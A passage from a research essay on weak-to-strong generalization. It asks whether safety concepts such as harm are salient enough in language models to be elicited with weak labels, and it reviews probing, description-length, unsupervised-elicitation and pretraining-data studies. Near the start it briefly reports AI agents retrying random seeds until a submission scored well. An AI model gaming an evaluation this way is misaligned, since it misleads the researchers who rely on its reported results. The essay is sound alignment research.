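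The low figures also depend on the training method. Wen and colleagues' AI agents reached 0.97 on chat preferences, but the exact figure is hard to trust because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried random seeds until one scored well. The improvement over 0.23 is too large to dismiss, though, and anchoring also raised the helpfulness figure from 0.24 to about 0.9 without any feedback from scoring.

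A shortfall specific to safety could still exist for subtler harms than these datasets contain. In most of the harmlessness experiments, the supervisor matched at least 86% of the test labels, and the strong model had only a few points to gain. Future studies need harms that small models judge badly and large ones judge well, because otherwise there is little gap to recover.

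## What it means for a concept to be salient

If weak labels recover some safety traits less well than others, it may be because those traits are less salient to the strong model. Burns and colleagues expect weak labels to work best for salient concepts, but they list a good definition of salience as an open question. Without one, the explanation is hard to test, because anyone can call a concept non-salient after the model fails to learn it.

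"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports an attempt to make a concept more salient. Students first learned to predict the text of the conversations in the ChatGPT preference data, ignoring which responses the raters preferred, and then trained on the preferences. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Greater salience may explain the gain, but people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, so the students could also have learned something new from them.

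### Measures of a single concept

Burns and colleagues suggest measuring how linearly a model represents a concept, which usually means measuring a linear probe's accuracy on held-out examples. But accuracy doesn't show how difficult the concept is to extract. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kind of probe on a control task that gave each word a random part of speech. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the random one, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo encodes the random tags better than the real ones. Their probe was a small neural network, which can memorize more than a linear probe can. But even with linear probes, accuracy is little help in comparing the salience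 of harm and "sounds alarming" once it reaches 99% for both.

Another candidate is the share of the variation in activations that a concept accounts for. To calculate it, a researcher uses linear regression to predict each activation φ from the concept's value f alone:

R² = 1 − (average of ‖Wf − φ‖²) / (average of ‖φ‖²)

Here W contains the regression weights, and φ is measured from its average. In the earlier example with truth and tone, each concept's share of the variance is proportional to its squared strength, and these squared strengths determine which concept a student follows at first. If truth has strength 1 and tone has strength 1.5, truth accounts for 31% of the variance and tone for 69%.

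A concept can account for so little of the variance in a model's activations that it looks absent, even when the model computes it perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of 32 binary numbers. It had to report one of the numbers (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four others was odd (the hard feature). The network learned both tasks perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. On a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. The easy feature still dominated when the researchers taught the network the hard one first. A subtle concept of harm could likewise account for little of the variance in a model that uses it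 reliably.

The simplest measure of salience is a model's accuracy when asked a question with no examples in the prompt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* for Llama 3 models that had been pretrained but not turned into chatbots. The models scored 60% at judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 48% at judging solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), and 50% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). Guessing would give about 50%. After training on labels they had produced themselves, the same models reached 91%, 77% and 68%.

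Much of the failure came from the format of the task. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This closed 53 to 93% of the gap between a bare prompt and a prompt with many correctly labeled examples. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing the kind of question and answer involved. They also noticed that the original prompts ended with a space, which makes Llama models predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for bare prompts and more for prompts with examples. A low score from a bare prompt is therefore weak evidence that a concept isn't salient.

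### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov's own proposal is description length. Suppose two people both have a model's activations, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first block of yes-or-no labels at one bit each. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain the probe after every block. The total cost is

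L = t₁ − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. If a probe predicts well after seeing only a few labels, the total is small. On ELMo's lowest layer, sending the real parts of speech took 173 kilobits and sending the random ones took 302. Description length therefore ranks the tasks sensibly where accuracy did not.

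This measure can still mislead, because its ranking of concepts may depend on the number of labels. Suppose a probe for harm learns nothing from the first 1,000 labels, which take one bit each to encode, but then needs only 0.1 bits per label. A probe for "sounds alarming" also starts at one bit per label, but needs only 0.7 bits after the first 125. The total is lower for "sounds alarming" with 1,000 labels (about 740 bits, against 1,000 for harm), but lower for harm with 10,000 labels (1,900 bits, against about 7,000).

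Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) make this criticism in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* and suggest fixing the level of performance instead. One of their measures is the number of examples a probe needs to reach a chosen loss. Wu and Wei measured something similar when they counted how many truth labels models of different sizes needed.

### Which feature fine-tuning adopts

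All these measures describe one concept at a time, but training on weak labels has to select one concept over competing ones. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied this competition in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* to explain why BERT, an early Google language model, makes crude mistakes after fine-tuning. It classifies "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer," apparently because the sentences contain the same words. Yet probes on BERT's activations can detect who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy.

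In their experiments, a target feature always determines the label, and a rival feature usually accompanies it. The training set starts with examples that have both features or neither. The researchers then replace some of these with examples that have only the rival, correctly labeled as negative. They define the relative extractability of the target as

(description length of the rival) / (description length of the target)

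so a value above 1 means that the target is the easier feature to learn. To measure description length they train the whole model, not just a probe on frozen activations.

The first experiment used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The rival feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, relative extractability was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples separated the two features. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the rival feature even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

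They then fine-tuned language models on 20 sets of sentences to judge whether each sentence was grammatical. In one set, the target was subject-verb agreement, and grammatical sentences also tended to be longer. For each set, they found the smallest share of separating examples that led to nearly perfect performance. This share had a rank correlation with relative extractability of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. Its correlations with the description length of the target alone were only 0.44 and 0.48. Both models could learn every target when no other feature competed with it, so an easier feature sometimes kept them from using a target they could learn.

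These results support the earlier point that a concept's probe accuracy does not account for competing concepts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes similar findings for images. When two features predicted the label equally well, networks usually relied more on the one that was easier to read linearly before training.

Reinforcement learning seems to have the same bias. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it didn't. For three targets of increasing difficulty, examples that separated the target from a rival feature had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model stopped following the rival. The hardest target involved counting spaces, so these tasks were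 very different from recognizing harm.

Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) adds that extractability doesn't carry over easily to learning from examples in a prompt. Lovering and colleagues' labels were also all correct, which is the most important limitation for the elicitation argument. Separating examples helped because their labels contradicted the rival. A weak supervisor that mistakes alarming requests for harmful ones would label many of those examples as harmful, and adding more of them could strengthen the rival.

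### What a search without labels finds

A concept might also count as salient if a search without labels finds it. This idea comes partly from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, which proves that any yes-or-no property h of the questions can minimize the loss of contrast-consistent search (CCS) as well as truth can. If the probe outputs h for the "yes" version of a question and 1 − h for the "no" version, both terms of the loss are zero. The loss therefore can't explain why a search would find truth instead of something else.

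To see what searches find, the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other label-free methods then did no better than chance at detecting whether a review was positive, and often separated the prompts by the added word instead. Adding the opinion of a character called Alice had a similar effect. In the first test, CCS runs that differed only in their random starting weights found different features, so by this definition a concept could be salient in one run and not in the next.

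Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on more realistic data. They used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and tried bare prompts, prompts with random labels, and "bootstrapped" prompts, in which the model's answers from one round become examples for the next. They also trained probes with CCS, with principal component analysis (PCA), and with correct labels for the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. They combined many probes into ensembles and mixed label-free training with labels from the easy task.

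For the math test, each GSM8K problem came with one correct solution and one incorrect solution, and the model had to pick the correct one. The researchers added a cue that favored one of the two at random:

- **Sycophancy:** the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as that solution.
- **Punctuation:** the solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods.
- **Tense:** the solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

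The cues were unrelated to which solution was correct, so a method that tracked truth could have ignored them. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the sycophancy cue, whereas most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation cue and within 2 with the tense cue. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was the most salient of the three. But a professor's answer is usually good evidence about a math problem, and an exclamation point is not, so the larger drop could also reflect a change in which solution Llama treated as correct.

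The other tests used concepts that occur naturally in the text. One dataset, LIAR, contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked about leaning, and all but ensembles of PCA probes still did so when the prompt asked whether the statements were correct.

The news comments had labels for toxicity and for sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the sexual explicitness labels. Toxicity is a crude form of harm, so this result is evidence against the idea that safety concepts are always less salient than other concepts, even though truth was less salient than another concept in the political statements.

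But harm can also be less salient than other features. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same study, reports that label-free methods did poorly at telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, even when half the training examples were malicious. It attributes this partly to salient features such as length. Toxicity often shows in a comment's wording, whereas a malicious command can look much like an ordinary one, so how salient harm is may depend a great deal on the kind of harm.

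The political result is hard to interpret because a model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether a politician's claim about, say, a state budget is accurate. If it doesn't, the result reflects a failure of the Encoding premise rather than low salience. The PCA ensembles did better, so the activations probably contained some information about truth, but a fair test of salience would use only statements that the model can judge correctly when no other feature competes with truth.

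Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, and weak labels could change the outcome. As in the example with truth and tone, enough weak labels would let a student rule out political leaning if it were unrelated to the supervisor's errors. A search without labels can't do this, so their results probably overstate the problem posed by such rivals. But if the supervisor tends to believe claims from one party, the salience of political leaning becomes a problem for the student.

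### Labels that a model makes for itself

The strongest evidence that pretrained models have salient safety concepts comes from Wen and colleagues. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that predict one another. For a set D of labeled examples, it maximizes

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The sum is large if the model can confidently predict each label yᵢ from the others, which should be possible when all the labels follow one concept. The contradiction count rules out label sets in which, for example, response A is labeled better than B and B better than A. The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

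The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. Occasionally it keeps a change that lowers U, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that maximizing this kind of coherence is the same as minimizing description length, with the pretrained model's predictions as the starting point. By that argument, ICM looks for the labels with the shortest description given the model's predictions.

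The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with the best CCS probe and with models trained on human or correct labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per example) |

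On Alpaca, the human training labels were themselves weak, since each came from a single annotator, while the test labels were majority votes among four. The pretrained model's concept of a "helpful and harmless" response matched the majority votes slightly better than a model trained on the single-annotator labels did. But the labels combine helpfulness with harmlessness, so the pretrained model may have done well mainly by recognizing helpful answers.

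Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model from the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, using ICM labels for 5,000 pairs of responses. The chatbot they trained with it did about as well overall as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding, whereas one would expect the opposite if safety concepts were especially hard to elicit. However, another Anthropic reward model produced those scores, and the two reward models could share mistakes about safety.

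Other researchers have had trouble repeating the Alpaca result. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They came close to the accuracy of training on correct labels with a method that combined bootstrapping with consistency checks and needed much less compute. But when they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly 10 points of accuracy, while their label-free methods mostly gained nothing. The larger set probably taught the models something new, which a search for existing concepts can't do.

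They also found that the TruthfulQA consistency rule leaks information about the correct labels, because it uses them to decide which answers must receive the same label. Wen and colleagues had found that removing the consistency checks made the results only moderately worse, so the leak is unlikely to explain most of the score.

To find where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems, exactly one of which contained the word "sun," and asked which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, and they concluded that the concept isn't salient to the model. The model lacks only an association between the word "sun" and a "better" poem. The word is very easy to detect, and a handful of labeled pairs would probably be enough to teach a model the rule.

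### The measure that fits the elicitation argument

The poem example shows why being found by a search is a poor definition of salience for the elicitation argument. The argument assumes that labels are available, so salience should depend on how many the student needs before it follows the intended concept instead of a rival. A few labels can be enough to identify a concept that no search would find. Searches can also find concepts that might only reflect the wording of the prompt, or might not fit the labels once they are added.

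Relative description length is therefore the best of these measures. It accounts for how many labels it takes to learn both a concept and its rival, and in Lovering and colleagues' experiments it predicted which feature models adopted. Researchers could also avoid the problem with dataset size by comparing how many labels it takes to reach the same loss on each concept. They should use examples for which the concepts imply different labels, and they would still have to account for how well each concept fits the weak labels.

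One important rival concept is the supervisor's own judgment. A developer can measure how many bits it takes to describe the weak labels given the strong model's activations, which requires no correct labels, and then compare this with the number of bits for correct labels on a small set that experts have checked. If the weak labels take fewer bits, the student will probably learn to copy the supervisor. Larger students copied fewer of a small model's errors, so weak labels from small models should take relatively more bits to describe as students grow, while labels from people could take fewer.

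It isn't clear how well this measure would work for harm, because Lovering and colleagues tested it on grammar, with correct labels and much smaller models. A developer also has to know the rival concepts to use it. Searches without labels could help identify them, since any concept they find instead of harm is a rival worth measuring.

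## Pretraining text as a source of salience

Developers could guess in advance which concepts will need few labels if they knew why pretraining makes some concepts more prominent than others. One hypothesis is that a concept becomes prominent when it often helps the model predict the next word. Sentiment often does. If a recipe review begins "The dough never rose and I," the next words are more likely to be "threw it out" than "ate three slices." Topic and toxicity also affect much of the text that follows them. Correctness matters in textbooks and on question-and-answer forums, where a wrong step leads to a wrong result or a correction. But whether an answer about a drug dose breaks one company's safety policy helps predict very little of the text on the internet.

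Suppose a concept matters at a fraction p of the positions in a text, and knowing it reduces prediction loss by s bits at each one. The average reduction is then p × s bits per token. If sentiment reduces loss by 0.1 bits at one position in 20, the average is 0.005 bits per token. If compliance with a particular policy reduces loss by 1 bit but matters at only one position in 100 million, the average is 500,000 times smaller. These numbers are invented, but the real differences could easily be this large.

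For pretraining to make a concept salient, representing it must also improve the model's predictions beyond what the concepts it already tracks provide. If a model already represents how alarming a request sounds, representing whether the request is harmful may add little, because people's replies depend partly on how it sounds. That would fit Tsatsos's finding that harm probes often flag benign requests.

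An early precedent is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte at a time. The network never saw a sentiment label, but one of its 4,096 units came to track sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and a classifier that used every unit reached 92.9%. On a different set of film reviews, a dozen labeled examples were enough to match some earlier systems trained on the full dataset. Eliciting safety traits with weak labels would ideally work the same way, with a few labels picking out a feature the network had already learned, but the labels in this study were correct.

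The network did less well on text unlike its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy leveled off after about ten labels and rose by little more than a percentage point as the number of labels grew 10,000-fold. Radford and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the product reviews it was trained on rarely discuss things like hospitality and atmosphere. If so, more labels helped little because the network had learned little about these distinctions from its training text.

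### Words that appear together

The hypothesis has some theoretical support. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from a table of which words follow which contexts and splits it into separate patterns, such as one that distinguishes plants from animals. In this theory, the larger a pattern's singular value, the more of the table it accounts for and the faster a model learns it.

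Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in real models. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation with a linear formula,

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation for the subject (the country) and o is the activation from which the model produces the object (the city). They then used the formula to edit s, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that worked is the relation's causality score.

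Causality correlated at r = 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the pretraining text. Mean causality was above 0.9 once the typical pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which training checkpoints were available, it didn't matter how early in training a relation reached the threshold.

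These thresholds are low. OLMo-7B's pretraining data has about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 appearances is one for every 2 billion tokens. If similar thresholds apply to safety concepts, toxicity and ordinary kinds of harm easily meet them, and only something as rare as a particular company's policy might not. But the thresholds only concern whether a concept has a linear representation, and a concept that meets them could still be much less prominent than competing concepts.

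A model can also answer questions about a relation correctly without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the constellation a star belongs to correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples in the prompt, but the causality score was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together 21 times on average in the pretraining text. A linear probe could similarly underestimate how well a model can use a rare safety concept.

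It is uncertain how far these results apply to harm. They are correlations, and common relations may also be simpler than rare ones. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for future work because such relations are harder to count. Harm is hard to count too, since no pair of words marks every harmful act. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. It measured how well small models linked words to the things they describe. Counts of words appearing together explained the early improvement, but later improvement diverged from those counts.

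### How much the prediction loss depends on a concept

Word counts are an indirect test, because the hypothesis is about how much a concept matters for prediction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, came closer to measuring this. They used a linear probe to find the k directions that encode a concept, then computed the gradient g, which describes how small changes to an activation would change the prediction loss. The share of the gradient along the concept's directions is

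π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

where the columns of U are the k directions. In a model with d dimensions, random directions would have an average share of k/d, so the researchers calculated log₂ of π divided by k/d. They subtracted the same quantity for a control probe, trained on labels assigned to words at random, and called the result Concept Energy. A value of 2 means that the loss is four times as concentrated on the concept's directions as on the control's, after allowing for chance.

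Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, including parts of speech and types of named entity, across 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 in the 1-billion-parameter one. This order is expected if the pressure to predict text creates the representation. But when they instead used the point at which half of a concept's total energy had accumulated, the energy came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. They also caution that the measure doesn't show that a model uses a concept.

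The 12 concepts did not include truth or harm. Researchers could test the hypothesis fairly easily by measuring both, along with toxicity and compliance with a written policy, and checking whether the concepts with the most energy also need the fewest labels. They would have to choose the text carefully, because toxicity rarely helps to predict anything in Wikipedia articles, which Wang and colleagues used to compute their gradients.

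### Adding and removing harmful text

A stronger test is to change the pretraining text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered web dataset, mixed with text from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models on each mixture.

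They then trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to predict human judgments of whether a text was toxic. On average, the probes were 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. This gain is small for such an extreme change in data, but the average covers hundreds of heads, many of which probably have little to do with toxicity. The number of heads with highly accurate probes increased more noticeably.

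A toy experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why frequency might help. They trained tiny transformers on 12 kinds of sequence with four dimensions to represent them, so some directions had to overlap. They measured a sequence's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other. Rare sequences were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as they became more frequent. If rare safety concepts overlap with other concepts in the same way, it may be hard to select one without the other using weak labels. The researchers didn't measure entanglement in the OLMo models.

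They did measure how easily they could make the models less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of text the models generated from ToxiGen prompts.

| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of activations | 19.8 | 2.6 |
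| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model before any intervention but less toxic after every one. Strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the weak-steering result is more convincing. The last row is the most relevant to weak labels because the preferences used there were general, not specifically about toxicity. Those preferences reduced toxicity by 22 points in the model with 4chan text and by less than 3 in the model without it. Perhaps toxicity was easier to target with these labels because it was more prominent in the first model, although that model also had more room for a reduction.

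Steering worked best with around 10% toxic text and less well above that, even though the models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving. The experiment had no control model trained on the same amount of extra text from a non-toxic forum, so some of the benefit could come from having more data or more informal conversation.

The tags that Sam and colleagues added to unsafe passages during pretraining also fit the hypothesis. They inserted a tag at random, with a 5% chance at each position, and the model had to predict it like any other token, so recognizing harm helped with about one in 20 predictions in those passages. That could explain why starting the safety data earlier improved separability mainly in the version with tags. But since the tags work as harm labels, the result is weak evidence about harm concepts that arise without labeling.

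Greater separability didn't always make the models safer. Harm was easiest to separate in models that had the safety data from the start, but under ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those given only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training.

Filtering pretraining text has had mixed results. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text related to biological threats durably removes the knowledge, but filtering doesn't seem to prevent toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. This may be because dangerous technical knowledge comes from a few documents, while evidence about what is toxic or harmful is spread across the whole corpus. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found something similar for neutral concepts such as the order of the months, whose geometry survived large changes to the word counts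 because many words contribute to it together. Deleting the most obviously harmful pages may therefore leave a model with a fairly clear concept of harm.

### Truth as a type of author

Truth fits the hypothesis less easily, because the internet contains many false statements and a model has to predict those too. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truth helps with prediction because some authors are more accurate than others. Accurate sources tend to share features such as a formal style and certain beliefs. A model that recognizes this type of author, which the researchers call a truthful persona, can better predict what the author will write about other subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth directions form similarly relies on the tendency of false statements to appear near other false statements.

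Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic equations from four invented authors. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one version of the data, two authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was truthful about different operators. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether the model was about to give a true answer, and tested them on operators the probes had not seen. The probes did better when the truthful authors formed a group. When they didn't, the results varied widely, so having true equations in the data was not enough to make the probes reliable.

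The models trained with a truthful group also computed both possible answers. Linear probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author came first. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for truthfulness therefore only has to change which answer a model outputs, which is the elicitation argument on a small scale. The experiment was simpler than real text because the model could see each invented author's name, and the true and false answers were equally hard to compute.

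The results for a real chatbot, Alpaca, are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning it on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, and about 160 training questions worked as well as 650. But the researchers point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and that "no" is often the right answer. Alpaca may therefore have mostly learned to reject the assumptions in questions. On a separate set of common misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error.

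If the persona account is right, a model learns from text something closer to "what a reliable author would write" than to truth. Weak supervision may have trouble separating the two, because human supervisors may also trust the formal style of such authors. The account also suggests that pretraining is unlikely to make compliance with a particular company's safety policy salient, because few authors on the internet follow its rules and so they form no obvious group for a model to recognize. Newer web text includes chatbot conversations, which might teach a model about cautious assistants in general, but those assistants' habits could differ from the policy.

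### Raising salience before using weak labels

If predicting text makes concepts salient, a developer could have the student predict relevant text before it sees any weak labels. Burns and colleagues call this step generative fine-tuning and cite Radford's sentiment unit as the precedent. Generative fine-tuning raised PGR on the ChatGPT preference data by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

The gain from generative fine-tuning is measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. Suppose the supervisor scores 65%, the student 66% and the ceiling 75%, for a PGR of 0.10. If generative fine-tuning raises the student to 68% and the ceiling to 77%, PGR is 3/12, or 0.25. Using the old ceiling would inflate it to 0.30. When Burns and colleagues also stopped training at the student's peak accuracy, which they needed correct labels to identify, PGR reached about 0.30 to 0.40, similar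 to their results on language benchmarks and chess.

Salience may not have been responsible, because some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models. If many of those explained tax law correctly, a student could learn tax law by predicting them, and then judge answers about tax better without any concept becoming more salient. Adjusting the ceiling doesn't completely solve this problem, because the ceiling model may already learn some of the same things from its correct labels. The extra text would then help it less than it helps the student, and PGR would rise. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting responses only from weaker models. Fine-tuning another student on an equal amount of unrelated conversation would also help.

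Generative fine-tuning could backfire, because it should strengthen every concept that helps to predict the responses, including competing concepts such as length and politeness. Whether it helps probably depends on which concept it strengthens most.

Burns and colleagues see a related problem with their whole setup. GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly included questions and answers like those in their science benchmark, but nobody has written down the judgments a superhuman model would need to make. The text-statistics hypothesis implies that those judgments would be less salient and so harder to elicit.

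"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports generative fine-tuning only on preference data, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness. Nobody seems to have compared the method's effect on a safety trait with its effect on an ordinary skill. A good comparison would give two copies of the same student comparable weak labels, one set for harm and the other for science. Before training on the labels, one copy would learn to predict unlabeled conversations in which harm matters, and the other would learn to predict the same amount of unlabeled science text. A weaker model would write all the text, and the ceiling models would get the same generative fine-tuning as the students. If safety traits are harder to recover because they are less salient, performance gap recovered (PGR) should rise more for harm than for science. If it rises as much or more for science, low salience is probably not the reason.

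## Encoded concepts and the concepts a model acts on

Weak labels may select the right concept without changing a model's behavior. The Use premise is that the selected concept then governs what the model does, but a successful probe doesn't establish that. A model might represent a request as harmful because doing so helps it predict text, and still answer the request.

Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse:

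- Decodable: a probe can predict the concept from the activations on new examples.
- Effective when altered: pushing the activations along the concept's direction changes the output.
- Used in ordinary operation: the differences in the concept that arise on real inputs change the output.

Suppose a model refuses whenever h + r is greater than 5, where h is how harmful the request is and r is how alarming it sounds. On real requests, h lies between 0 and 1, and r is either 0 or 10. A probe could read h perfectly, and a researcher who added 6 to h would make the model refuse everything. Yet r alone determines whether the model refuses a real request, so h makes no difference in ordinary operation. An experiment that pushes activations well beyond their usual range therefore can't show that a model uses a concept in ordinary operation.

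### Testing what a probe has found

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the kind of control that Voita and Titov used, in which every word gets a random part of speech. With ELMo's activations, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its extra tenth of a point on the real ones may reflect only memorization. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it can rank layers differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe higher accuracy than its second layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

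A probe's control has to suit the data. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in Hewitt and Liang's control task, so the best solution to that task is pure memorization. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that fits its data more closely. Its probes predict whether copying an intermediate state from a chain of thought lets a model recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. A similar control for harm would shuffle labels among requests with the same sentence structure.

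Passing such a test shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not be using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. Probes still detected tense in other sentences with up to about 80% accuracy. For one network, probe accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on ordinary data. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same kind of network started with random vectors, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

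A strong model trained on weak labels gets far more from pretraining than those networks did. Harm could therefore be easy to decode from the student even if training on the labels didn't connect it to the student's behavior. Burns and colleagues' probes were informative because they improved after weak training, so the training must have changed something in the model. Final accuracy alone would not have shown that the student used the concept.

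A more direct test is to remove the concept and see whether the model's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done about 94% of the time before any removal.

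| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT relies on part-of-speech information here, because removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. Probes also detect the start of a phrase well, but removing that information did no damage. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random did nearly as much damage as removing the grammatical relations.

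A null result from this test applies only to one point in the network, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 points for removing random directions. Deleting a concept also removes part of any correlated concept, so if deleting "harmful" made a student model worse, the model might have been using "sounds alarming" instead.

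### The gap between probes and answers

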